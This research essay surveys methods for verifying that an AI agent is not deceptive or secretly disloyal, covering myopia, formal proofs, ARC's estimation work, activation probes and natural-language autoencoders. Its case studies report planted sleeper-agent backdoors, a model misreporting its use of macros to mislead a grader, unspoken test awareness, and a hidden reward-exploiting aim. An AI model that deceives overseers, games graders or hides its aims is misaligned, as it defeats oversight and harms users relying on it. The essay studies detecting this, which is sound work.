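Since deception is so hard to find directly, Evan Hubinger proposed looking for a simpler property that rules it out. He calls the approach acceptability verification, and set it out in a research agenda that he began around 2020 and left unfinished. For a model *M*, let *S* mean that it is free of the danger in question, here deception. Let *A* mean that it has the simpler property, and *O* that an overseer with inspection tools judges it to have that property. Two of the conditions he sets are

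$$A(M) \Rightarrow S(M) \qquad \text{and} \qquad S(M) \text{ and } O(M) \Rightarrow A(M)$$

The property has to exclude deception, and the overseer has to be right about models that are not deceptive. The overseer does not have to detect deception in a model that is already trying to fool it. Hubinger hopes to start with a model too simple to deceive anyone and check it throughout training, so that the overseer would notice the model losing the simpler property before it could become deceptive. A user who receives the agent after training cannot make these checks and would depend on the developer's records.

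His main candidate for the property is myopia. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes a myopic predictor as one that makes each prediction as good as it can and never worsens an early prediction to make later ones easier. A myopic savings agent could still consider how a trade would turn out over ten years, but it would not choose today's trade to win trust that it could exploit later.

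This would help the user because a myopic agent, though it could still steal, would have no reason to wait. In the earlier threshold model, an agent that put no value on continued service would betray the user once the account passed 100,000, which happens in the first month. If it also ignored the penalty for failure, it would betray the user immediately. With waiting ruled out, a clean record would again be evidence of loyalty.

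Acceptability verification is a deductive argument. If the property rules out deception and the model has the property, then the model is not deceptive. Neither premise has been established. *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (Hubinger, 2022) warns that a short planning horizon may not be enough to rule out deception, because a model might cooperate with future versions of itself and so behave much like one that plans far ahead. The overseer's judgement that the model has the property is also only as reliable as the tools behind it, and it is evidence rather than proof unless those tools themselves yield proofs.

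### Hubinger's ladder

The same essay ranks the goals of transparency research roughly by difficulty. It distinguishes *best-case* transparency, understanding some chosen part of a model, from *worst-case* transparency, knowing whether a given structure exists anywhere in the model.

| Level | What researchers could do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Understand individual parts of a finished model |
| 2 | Understand how those parts arise in training |
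| 3 | Train a part to have a chosen property without merely fooling the tools |
| 4 | Tell whether a structure exists anywhere in a model that isn't deceptive |
| 5 | Tell how and why that structure arose |
| 6 | Reliably train such a structure out of a model that isn't deceptive |
| 7 | Detect deception as it develops, even if the model tries to hide it |
| 8 | Train that deception away |

For the savings agent, an inspector at level 1 might find a component that tracks how much risk the user can afford. At level 4, the inspector could determine whether any component tracks a rival's interest, provided the agent was not hiding one. But the inspector cannot check that condition at level 4.

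Hubinger thinks solving alignment comes within reach at level 6. Developers could use tools at that level to keep a model myopic throughout training, which would prevent deception from arising, so they wouldn't need to detect it. He expects level 7 to be harder because the tools have to withstand an intelligent opponent, whereas at level 6 they have to withstand only the training algorithm, which improves a model by small, local steps. An intelligent opponent might not need to know how the tools work. It could resolve to behave well, and think about little else, until something very strange happened.

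### Looking for loyalty itself

*How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* proposes looking for internal structures specific to loyalty. To advance someone's interests in situations nobody anticipated, a model must in some form represent who that person is and what they want, and give those wants special weight. Researchers could therefore train models with artificial loyalties, compare their activations with those of neutral models, and look for the same differences in other models.

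They could also look for traces of deliberation. An agent that decides this is a bad month to betray the user has still considered betrayal, and might give a noticeable probability to a transfer it does not make. If this is right, an agent waiting to betray the user differs internally from a loyal one even in months when the account looks the same. This is a hypothesis about what loyalty requires, and it has gaps. An agent that betrays the user only after receiving a password may leave no such traces until someone supplies it, and an agent that had resolved not to think about betrayal might leave very few.

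Strong signs that the savings agent gives a rival's interests special weight would be a good reason to dismiss it. Signs that it represents the user's interests would be weak evidence of loyalty, because even an agent waiting to betray the user has to know what the user wants in order to keep the user happy.

In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, hopes for a broader search, a "brain scan" with a high probability of finding many kinds of faults, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. Developers would use it as doctors use an MRI, to diagnose a problem and to check again after treating it. He set Anthropic the goal of using interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, and bet strongly that a dependable scan would exist within five to ten years.

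A scan that found most problems would be very useful even if it proved nothing. If it caught nine in ten disloyal agents and never flagged a loyal one, a clean result would cut a 5% probability of disloyalty to about 0.5%. Sixty months of good behavior would not lower a 5% probability that an agent is waiting to betray its user. But the scan would need to catch nine in ten of the agents that hide their aims.

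### No dangerous part anywhere

The conduct, mechanism and intent claims all have to rule something out everywhere, so finding one loyal-looking component can't prove any of them. Hubinger says alignment needs "no part of the model is dangerous" rather than "this part of the model is safe". In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda (2025) asks whether someone would have to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model before ruling out a mechanism for deception. He used to believe that interpretability was a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards, and now sees it as one useful layer of defence among several. The interpretability team he works with at Google DeepMind has also stopped trying to understand models completely, in favour of work it can test on current models (Nanda, 2025, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*).

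One way to reach a universal claim would be to list everything in the model and check each item. Olah suggests that a complete set of features, the patterns of activation that correspond to recognisable concepts, might make this possible, though he calls the idea vague and highly speculative. When Amodei wrote his essay, Anthropic had found over 30 million features in one medium-sized model, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* questions the strategy, since even a complete list of features may leave things out if a model isn't built entirely from them.

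A complete list might still not be enough, because deception can come from steps that are harmless on their own, as *Deep Deceptiveness* argues. The savings agent might contain an accurate model of the user, a tendency to keep its options open and an ability to spot unguarded assets, all of which a loyal agent could use. An inspector who approved each separately would not have shown that the agent never combines them to empty the account.

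In the discussion of Nanda's essay on deceptive AI, one commenter suggested that researchers who understood 99.9% of a model could avoid the problem by running only that part, leaving out whatever might be hidden in the rest. Another participant replied that an approximate account of a network can carry over more than its makers realise, for example in the exact values of its activations.

The more promising reply is to prove less. A saver afraid of an agent that waits for a larger balance could ask for a proof that the size of the balance makes no difference. Let π(*x*, *s*) be the agent's action in situation *x* when the account holds *s*, written as shares of the account instead of sums of money. The property would be

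$$\pi(x, s) = \pi(x, s') \quad \text{for all } s, s' \text{ between } 100{,}000 \text{ and } 1{,}000{,}000$$

With such a proof, good conduct at 100,000 would guarantee equally good conduct at 400,000 in otherwise identical situations, whatever the agent intended. Nobody would need to define the user's interest or list the rivals.

The property is too strict as it stands, because a loyal agent should sometimes consider the balance, such as when a larger sum calls for a different tax arrangement. Applying the property only to transfers out of the account would allow for that, but a disloyal agent could then lose the money to an accomplice through bad trades. The agent could also wait for a different signal, such as access to a second account. The user would have to think of each further signal and then get a separate proof for it.

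## Formal guarantees built from a network's mechanisms

Suppose the saver decides to ask for a proof that, for example, the size of the balance never affects the agent's transfers. A network with fixed weights that reads a limited amount of text can receive only finitely many inputs, so running the network on all of them is, in principle, always one method of proof.

A network that reads four symbols from a set of 64 has 64⁴, or 16,777,216, possible inputs, and a computer can check all of them. Language models read tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With 100,000 possible tokens in each of 1,000 positions, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, while the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. A usable proof about such a network would have to cover enormous numbers of inputs in one step, which requires knowing something about how the network handles all of them.

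### A network that finds the largest number

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether this kind of knowledge shortens proofs. They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to return the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of inputs.

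The researchers wanted theorems that put a floor under a network's average score:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(\text{correct answer}, M(t))\big] \ge b$$

Here *t* is an input drawn at random, *M*(*t*) is the network's answer, *f* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and *b* is the accuracy the proof guarantees. Each proof has two parts. The first is a mathematical argument that a certain program, given the weights of any network of this design, never returns a number above that network's true accuracy. The second is a record of running the program on one network's weights. This record makes up nearly all of the proof, so Gross and colleagues measured a proof's length by counting the arithmetic operations in the run.

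The argument holds for every network of this design, so a mistaken theory of how the network works can make the guarantee too low to be useful but cannot make it false. A user could therefore use a theory from a developer or another AI without trusting either.

The researchers worked out the mechanism in one network, then checked that the others worked the same way. Attention sets how much each input number contributes to the answer. It gives larger numbers more weight, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one. If the input is 12, 50, 47 and 30, the 50 gets about 98% of the attention. A second part copies the numbers to the output in proportion to the attention they receive, so the network usually outputs the largest. The order of the numbers hardly matters, and a third path, which carries the last number straight to the output, contributes almost nothing.

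The first shortened proof uses only some of this. Attention takes a weighted average, so an input with four different numbers behaves like a blend of simpler inputs, each containing at most the largest number, the last number and one other. If the network is right on all of those simpler inputs, it must also be right on the original. The program has to check at most 64³ (262,144) combinations of three numbers, and it assumes the worst about their order.

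Even shorter proofs consider two numbers at a time and rely on the rest of the mechanism for what they no longer check.

| Method of proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Three numbers at a time | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Two numbers at a time | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Two at a time, without matching up shared inputs | 2 million | 34.9% |
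| Two at a time, with a crude limit on the direct path | 2 million | 0.0003% |

The drop from 70.2% to 34.9% shows how much a small piece of knowledge can matter. Suppose one part of a network adds 10 to the right answer's score when the last number is even and nothing when it is odd, while another part does the reverse. The total is always 10. A proof that takes the worst case of each part separately guarantees only zero, because it combines the first part's result for an odd number with the second part's result for an even one. Gross and colleagues avoided much of this loss by moving everything that depended mainly on the shared number into one place before taking worst cases.

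The three-number proof guarantees that the network is right on at least 95.3% of inputs. That allows up to about 787,000 errors, although the true number is nearer 13,000. A similar proof about a savings agent's conduct would allow a betrayal in up to one decision out of 21. The saver who wanted less than a 1% chance of betrayal over ten years needed a betrayal rate of at most about one in seven million.

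However, this proof also identifies the inputs for which it guarantees the right answer. An operator could let the agent act alone on those and refer the rest to the user. If the agent made 20 decisions a day and real situations were distributed like the test inputs, the user would handle about one referral a day, which might be acceptable in return for certainty about the other 19 decisions.

The number of steps in the three-number proof grows with the cube of the vocabulary size and the square of the number of positions. For 100,000 tokens in 1,000 positions, that comes to roughly 10²¹ steps, which a large data centre could manage, so the number of inputs isn't the main obstacle to doing this at scale. But the calculation assumes a network with one layer and a mechanism as simple as picking the largest number.

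### Small errors that add up

In a real network, an explanation usually fits only approximately. Gross and colleagues' account of attention is very good by the standards of the field. In the matrix that governs how attention depends on the numbers, the pattern they identified is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest. The rest looks like noise, but a proof has to assume that it does as much damage as possible.

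That matrix is a product of several others. When the researchers simplified each of these separately, the individual errors were small, but their worst-case combination was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the resulting guarantee worthless. They could have avoided the problem by multiplying out the full matrices, but the shorter proof was supposed to save that work.

More layers make this worse. If the worst-case error doubled at each of 50 layers, it would grow about 10¹⁵-fold, even if the actual errors cancelled. Someone would have to explain why they cancel, and Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short explanation a human could understand.

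Across the 102 proof strategies, shorter proofs left less of the network unexplained, and among proofs of a given length, the guarantee was tighter when the explanation fitted the network better. Compact proofs can therefore also be used to test explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends them for this because they favor explanations that are both accurate and simple.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) used formal proofs to settle a disagreement between two earlier studies about how the same small networks combine the elements of a mathematical group. The paper converted both accounts and a new one into proofs, and the new one gave tighter guarantees from shorter proofs. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) studied the MLP layer, a standard part of language models that the largest-number networks lack. Earlier researchers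 had worked out the algorithm some networks use for clock-style addition but had treated this layer as a black box. The paper explains how the layer contributes to the calculation and supports the explanation with a formal proof.

These are real advances, but the tasks are still small sums with known right answers.

### Estimates that someone can revise

Gross and colleagues suggest that it might help to estimate what typically happens instead of assuming the worst. If a hundred unexplained parts can each shift an output by 1 in either direction, a proof has to allow for a total shift of 100. If the shifts are independent, they will usually partly cancel, leaving a total shift of about 10. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research nonprofit that funded the work on compact proofs, has made this kind of estimate its main project.

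The basic rule, which Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, call the presumption of independence, is that without any information about how two quantities are related, one should estimate

$$\mathbb{E}[XY] \approx \mathbb{E}[X]\,\mathbb{E}[Y]$$

The main example concerns prime numbers. A random whole number up to *N* is prime with a probability of about 1/ln *N*. To estimate how often *x* and *x* + 2 are both prime, one can treat the two events as independent and multiply their probabilities, which gives 1/(ln *N*)². The same reasoning gives the same estimate for *x* and *x* + 1, but that estimate is badly wrong because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even. Anyone who notices this has to discard it. For *x* and *x* + 2, the known corrections raise the estimate by about 30%, and somebody might still find another correction.

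This kind of argument is called a *heuristic argument*. Christiano and colleagues want a program that takes a claim and a set of heuristic arguments and returns a best guess, which it revises as it receives more arguments. A proof checker, by contrast, returns no verdict until it has a complete proof. A proof has to rule out every possible hidden relationship, so it is much harder to get than an estimate, which only has to account for the relationships someone has noticed.

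*Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a catastrophe occurs only if three conditions all hold. If each has a one-in-a-million chance and they are independent, the chance of catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. About three million runs are enough to estimate the three chances separately, but observing the catastrophe directly would take around 10¹⁸ runs. The reliance on independence is a weakness for a user who fears a hidden plan, because such a plan could make the conditions occur together.

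Suppose that emptying the savings account requires an open transfer permission, a gap in monitoring and a plausible excuse, each available one day in a thousand. If they are independent, all three coincide on one day in a billion. But a disloyal agent that found one of them might arrange the other two, which could bring the true figure close to one in a thousand. The independence assumption fails if something inside the agent coordinates these conditions, and the user wanted to find out whether anything does.

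In the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026), Michael Winer writes that harmless parts can add up to deception, so the pieces into which a method divides a network must also be unable to produce it together. ARC hopes that whenever an estimate fails badly, some structure in the network explains the failure, and that a program could use this structure as advice to correct the estimate. The explanation need not make sense to a person, and Neyman and colleagues expect that it could be as large as the network and just as hard to read.

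Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) study a precise version of this hope in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*. The conjecture is, roughly, that if a network has a property that would be an outrageous coincidence in a random network, then there is advice about it that lets a fast program distinguish it from nearly all random networks. They propose a type of wide network as a test case because its outputs are almost independent. Even if the conjecture is true, such advice would not prove that a network has the property, since the program could occasionally accept one that lacks it.

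### From random networks to trained ones

ARC now judges its methods by whether they beat sampling (running a network on random inputs and averaging the results). Its *matching sampling principle* holds that for any type of network and any computing budget, some method that works from the network's structure does at least as well as sampling.

The best evidence so far comes from *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), which estimates the average output of simple networks without running any inputs through them. The method starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates, layer by layer, the average of each activation, how the activations vary together, and some finer details of their distribution.

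In networks with two hidden layers of 256 units each, the best versions had about a thousandth of sampling's squared error for the same amount of computation. With four hidden layers, their error was 10 to 100 times smaller than sampling's, and with eight, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling.

The results for rare events matter more to the saver. With a budget equivalent to 5,695 samples, the method estimated probabilities of about one in 570,000 with a typical error under 30%. That many samples would usually contain no such event. The method continued to outperform sampling down to probabilities of nearly one in 57 million, rarer than the one in seven million the saver needed.

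But these networks had random weights. A random network has learned nothing, so it cannot be loyal or disloyal, and its parts are close to independent. Wu and colleagues call trained networks a key challenge, and suggest treating their weights as partly structure selected by training and partly random. They also used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another. This was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, perhaps because the estimates become less reliable once the weights are no longer random. The Alignment Research Center has since launched a public contest to improve the estimates for random networks.

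Progress on trained networks is at a much smaller scale. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* collects tiny networks, several of them trained to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. One with 10 weights is wrong on about one in 13,000 inputs, and the researchers could derive that rate from the weights with a handful of calculations. They more or less understand one with 32 weights. For one with 432 weights, which is right 95.3% of the time, they worked out what several units do but could not use this to estimate its accuracy well. They would consider it a major breakthrough even to match the estimate they can get by sampling, which means running the network on random inputs.

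Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, writes in *Returning to ARC* that anyone can measure how often GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model, solves a certain kind of mathematics problem, but nobody can predict the rate by analysing how the model works. He thinks explanations that would allow such predictions very likely exist. He gives less than even odds that finding them is not much harder than training the model, and puts ARC's chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. He still considers the work worth doing, because he thinks existing methods may stop working on more capable AI systems and success would greatly reduce the risk of AI takeover.

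*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* points out that an explanation of why a model performs well may not need to include scheming, because scheming contributes nothing to that performance. For example, a complete explanation of how the savings agent earns 1% a month could leave out what it would do at 220,000. In a 2026 reply, a researcher who had returned to ARC said that the group had much clearer answers to most questions of this kind than it had a year earlier, though not necessarily more comforting ones.

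ARC's most direct answer would be mechanistic anomaly detection, which would flag cases where a model's output looks good for the wrong reasons. Flagging such cases comes close to checking intent. Winer reports that nobody has yet turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that work on it is mostly on hold.

### A model of the world and a definition of harm

In the examples so far, the inputs were lists of numbers and the right answers were obvious. A savings agent acts on brokers, markets and people, so a guarantee about its network's outputs has to be linked to the effects of those outputs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a programme for such guarantees with three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable.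 A *verifier* produces a certificate that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right, and others can check this certificate.

A proof about a network alone leaves out how the network's outputs affect the world. Suppose the specification forbids any transfer except to the user's own bank account, and the verifier proves that the agent never orders a forbidden transfer. The agent could still persuade the user to send the money to an accomplice. If the world model doesn't include the influence of messages on the user, the certificate will be valid even when this happens.

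The certificate can state a probability instead of a certainty, but it is only as reliable as its weakest component. If the user thinks there is a 1% chance that the world model omits some route to the money, the real risk of theft could still be as high as about 1%, even with a proof that the chance within the model is one in a million.

World models are easiest to trust where people have built the surroundings to be predictable, such as a broker's order system, and weakest for markets and human behaviour. ARC faces the same problem, and proposes to learn about the world, but not the AI, from ordinary samples. Winer's reason is that training may have shaped a model to deceive its inspectors, whereas nature has not been shaped to deceive anyone. That is reasonable for the weather or for share prices over a long period, but not for an agent with a planted loyalty, because whoever planted it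 can choose when to send the triggering message.

The specification has received less attention than the other parts. Winer calls the question of what to align a system to the most neglected part of ARC's agenda. One way to make the problem easier is to specify something narrower than loyalty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) specifies *corrigibility*, meaning that an agent accepts correction and shutdown. The paper's agent has five goals in strict order of priority: defer to the human, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects, and do the task.

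Nayebi proves that an agent that maximises these five goals will be corrigible in a single round of interaction, and that small errors in learning or pursuing them lead to a correspondingly small chance of failure. But the theorem bounds the error over every possible history, and nobody can measure that error in a trained network by testing it. An agent that pursued the goals perfectly until month 80 would show no error in any test before then.

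He extends the result to many rounds, but the conditions are hard to meet. The safety margins must be larger than a quantity that rises as the agent cares more about the future. The weights on the goals limit these margins, so the conditions can hold only if the agent values each round at less than a ninth of the one before. Even then, the guaranteed limit on failures loosens more than ninefold with each extra round. An agent that short-sighted would have little reason to wait for a larger balance anyway.

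### What no general method can decide

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no program can correctly determine for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Some programs have the property "never betrays its user" and others don't, so no program can correctly check every program for loyalty.

Rice's theorem concerns a single method that must work for every program, so it is compatible with proofs about particular programs. Engineers have proved that certain compilers and operating-system kernels meet their specifications, largely because they designed them with a proof in mind. The theorem also doesn't apply to a network with fixed weights and a limit on its input, since running it on every possible input would settle any question about its outputs. An agent that can write unlimited notes and run code it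 has written is closer to the general case that the theorem covers.

Nayebi proves a related result about agents that an attacker has modified. For any computer program, one can build an agent that does something catastrophic if the program ever finishes and otherwise does nothing. A method that could always tell whether an agent will ever misbehave could therefore tell whether any program will ever finish. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no method can do that. Nayebi concludes that overseers must restrict the kinds of agents they allow, accept statistical guarantees, or rely on several layers of incentives, detection and response.

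The problem becomes decidable if the question covers only a fixed number of steps. A proof issued when the agent started work might cover only the first 12 months, but the user could ask for a new 12-month proof each month and withdraw the money if none arrived. If each proof accounted for everything that could happen in its 12 months, an agent planning to betray the user in month 80 would fail to get one in month 69.

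Nayebi also states that a computer can carry out the fixed-length check quickly (in randomised polynomial time). That claim needs more caution, because an agent could be designed to betray the user only if a random message solves a certain logic puzzle. Its chance of betrayal would be exactly zero only if the puzzle had no solution. A fast check that worked for all agents would therefore also be a fast way to tell whether any such puzzle can be solved, and nobody knows one. Sampling can show that betrayal is uncommon but cannot rule it out.

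Under widely accepted cryptographic assumptions, some behaviours can also be hidden so well that no efficient inspection can find them, even with full access to the weights. The Alignment Research Center hopes to avoid this problem by watching the training process and recording each new structure as it forms. The saver would again depend on the developer's records.

### What AI theorem provers change

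By late 2026, AI systems were proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, often in formal languages that let a computer check every step. Could they also prove that an agent is loyal?

AI provers should help with the search for proof strategies. Gross and colleagues devised their 102 strategies largely by hand, and an AI could try far more, including ones that rely on explanations too intricate for a person to follow. Christiano wants to automate as much of ARC's research as possible for similar reasons. AI provers can also check the ordinary software around an agent, such as the code that limits its transfers. Engineers know what they want to prove about such software, and have had to give up mainly because the proofs take so much labour.

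The user wouldn't need to trust the AI that found the proof, because a small, well-tested program can check it. But the program confirms only that the proof proves the theorem as written. Someone still has to read the theorem and decide whether it captures what the user cares about or only a stand-in such as the balance.

A true claim about a trained network's behaviour may have no proof of reasonable length, in which case better provers wouldn't help. If every true statement like "this network never does *B*" had a short proof, two classes of problems known as NP and coNP would be identical, and most computer scientists believe they are different. Developers could instead look for networks whose behaviour does have a short proof, much as engineers write software with verification in mind, but nobody has shown that such a network could manage money as well as today's agents do.

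A failed search would also be hard to interpret. Suppose an AI prover works on the savings agent for a month and finds no proof that it is loyal. The agent may be disloyal, it may be loyal for reasons too complex to prove, or the prover may have needed more time.

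## Reading aims from a network's internal activity

Nobody can yet prove what a large network will do, but whoever runs one can record its activations and search them for evidence of what it is doing and why. Suppose the savings agent is about to send 5,000 to an account it has never paid before. For every token the agent processes, each layer of its network produces a list of activations, perhaps several thousand numbers long. The developer can save these lists and would like to use them to learn whether the payment is meant to benefit the user.

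Current tools can turn such a list into a score, a set of concepts or a passage of English. The passage is the easiest of the three for a person to use, but the hardest to check.

### Probes

A *probe* produces a score. In its simplest form,

$$\text{score} = w \cdot h + b$$

where *h* is the activation, *w* is a list of weights of the same length, and *b* is a constant. Researchers collect activations from cases where they already know the answer, then adjust *w* and *b* until one kind of case scores high and the other scores low. The calculation is so cheap that a developer can run it on everything an agent does.

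Training a probe for disloyalty this way would require examples of disloyal agents, which are hard to obtain. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*, MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues (2024) built a probe without such examples. They studied "sleeper agents", models that Anthropic had trained to behave well until a trigger appeared. One wrote secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when the year was 2024. They wrote a short text asking the model whether it was doing something dangerous, and answered "yes" in one copy and "no" in another. The difference between the model's activations on the two copies gave them *w*.

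Although they had used no examples of the trigger or the bad behaviour, the probe predicted when the models would misbehave with an AUROC above 0.99. AUROC, also called AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing would give 0.5.

MacDiarmid and colleagues, who reported this result in 2024, warned that the way Anthropic had planted the behaviour might have made it unusually easy to detect. Their probe detects misbehaviour when the trigger is present, not a disposition to misbehave later. The savings agent's activations in month 60 may therefore contain nothing for such a probe to find. Running the probe on every transfer might still let the developer catch the theft in month 80 in time to stop it.

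A probe can also score well without revealing anything hidden. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) describes probes that detect whether certain reasoning steps are present while a model looks for security flaws in code. The probes' average AUCs ranged from 0.84 to 0.98, but classifiers that read only the model's written reasoning did about as well. If a savings agent's written reasoning already mentions the accomplice, there is no need to examine its activations. A probe for disloyalty has to detect it better than someone reading only the text could, especially when the text looks innocent.

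### Features and the Jacobian lens

Probes answer only the questions researchers thought to ask. A sparse autoencoder requires no question in advance. It converts an activation *h* into a much longer list of features *f*, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d f + b_d$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the two matrices *W* and the constants *b* to minimise

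$$\|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activation. The second penalizes every active feature, so the autoencoder learns to describe each activation with only a few features. Researchers or another AI then read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and name the feature based on them. For the 5,000 payment, the active features might have names like "bank transfer", "new recipient" and "builder's invoice". These names are interpretations, and a concept that was rare in the autoencoder's training text may have no feature.

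The *Jacobian lens* is a newer tool that also reads out concepts. A Jacobian is a table showing how much a slight change in each number in an earlier layer would change each number in a later layer. The lens averages these tables over many positions in many texts to get one fixed table per layer, which it uses to translate activations into words. In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) described an improved version in *Circuits Updates*. It groups similar activations, fits a separate table to each group, and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings.

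The lens reads out single tokens, so it might show "steal" but not "steal once the balance passes 220,000". It may also miss bad behaviour that a model has practised enough, because that behaviour may bypass the internal workspace the lens reads, much as an experienced driver changes gear without thinking about it. The lens's creators acknowledge this limit, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of May and June*.

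### Turning an activation into text

A *natural language autoencoder* describes an activation in ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built these autoencoders for three of Anthropic's Claude models in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Each consists of two modified copies of the model under study, called the *verbaliser* and the *reconstructor*.

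The process starts with a single activation, taken from one layer at one token. The verbaliser receives a fixed prompt in which this activation takes the place of one token, and writes a few short passages about it. The reconstructor sees only these passages, not the activation, and tries to rebuild the activation from them. Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce its error and rewards the verbaliser for text that makes the error small:

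$$\text{reward} = -\|h - \hat h\|^2$$

The researchers measure success as the fraction of variance explained. It is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always giving the average activation, and 1 if it rebuilds every activation perfectly. Their finished autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The reward does not require the text to be true, or even readable. The text is readable because, before the reward is applied, the verbaliser learns to imitate summaries by another model, Claude Opus 4.5. That model was instructed to describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at a given point in a text, so its summaries are guesses.

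Some biases from that first stage disappear in later training. *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders* describes an experiment that added the same sentence about Carthage to every summary. The sentence vanished from the verbaliser's output within 100 steps, or 12% of the later training, probably because output length was limited and a sentence that never changes doesn't help to rebuild any particular activation. A bias that varied with the subject could be harder to remove.

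Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also checked whether the text was a private code between the two copies. The reconstructor did only slightly worse when the researchers paraphrased the text, shuffled its points or translated it into French, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The researchers also tested whether the text describes something the model uses. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but included a line of code in its instructions that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then took the text reading at the end of that line, changed "reward" to "penalty", and used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations. When they added the difference to the model's own activations at that point, the model gave odd numbers much more often. Adding a random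 list of numbers instead had less effect.

This is good evidence that the reading had picked up a belief that influenced the answer. However, small changes to the prompt alter how Opus 4.6 responds, and the original behaviour does not seem to reproduce on the public version.

### What text readings showed about Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used the tool to audit Opus 4.6 before releasing it. An early version of the model sometimes answered English messages in other languages. In one case it replied in Russian, and the readings showed it treating the user as a Russian speaker well before the message mentioned vodka, the first plausible clue. This led the auditors to look for faulty training data. They found examples in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

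The training data independently confirmed this reading, which is rarely possible for questions about a model's intentions. In another case, the auditors gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The readings suggested that it had relied on an answer it had worked out beforehand, and a second interpretability method supported this account. References to deception appeared only when the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the mismatch but had not planned to deceive anyone. A savings agent with the same habit might report the balance it expected instead of the one the broker gave.

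A more worrying case came from the training of Claude Mythos Preview. The model was told to complete a task without using macros, which are small stored programs, but it used one anyway and added a line to its work stating that it had used none. According to the readings, it was thinking about how a grader would score it and added the line to mislead the grader. None of this reasoning appeared in anything the model wrote, so without the readings a careful reviewer could have found the macro but not the apparent reason for the line.

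#### Unspoken suspicion of a test

The auditors also wanted to know whether Opus 4.6 recognised tests without saying so. In one test, the model learns that an engineer who plans to replace it is having an affair. Opus 4.6 did not blackmail the engineer, and its written reasoning did not mention a test. But one text reading of its internal activity included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

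No one can directly observe what the model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the readings changed when the belief should have. For each conversation, they took readings at 50 random points in the model's responses and counted the conversation as test-aware if any reading referred to a test.

This happened in more than 5% of conversations for 10 of 16 standard tests. In seven of those 10, the model never mentioned a test. In a sample of 50 real coding sessions, the readings flagged two, both about designing tests. The rate stayed the same or fell when the researchers rewrote test questions to look more like real requests. It also rose and fell as expected when they used activation steering to make the model more or less aware of being tested.

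The readings therefore track the model's suspicion to some extent, but the percentages don't estimate how strongly it suspects a test. In the blackmail test, the model voiced suspicion in more conversations than the readings flagged. The 50 points covered only a small part of each long response, and readings taken right next to remarks voicing suspicion often detected none.

If the saver's agent leaves a staged account alone and the readings show that it treated the account as real, that is better evidence of loyalty than good behaviour alone. The clean result counts for less if the readings show that the agent suspected a test. Readings that show no suspicion also strengthen the result somewhat, but the blackmail test shows that they can miss suspicion even when the model states it openly.

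### Searching for a planted aim

The examples so far concern behaviour that auditors had already noticed. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors could also find an aim they knew nothing about. The researchers gave a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 the hidden aim of exploiting errors in the *reward model*, the program that scores a model's answers in training.

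To plant it, they first trained the model on invented documents about a fictional University of Oxford paper. The paper listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. They then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing its aim or how it had been trained. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the aim, using sparse autoencoders, behavioural tests and searches of the data. The fourth team, which could only chat with the model, did not find it.

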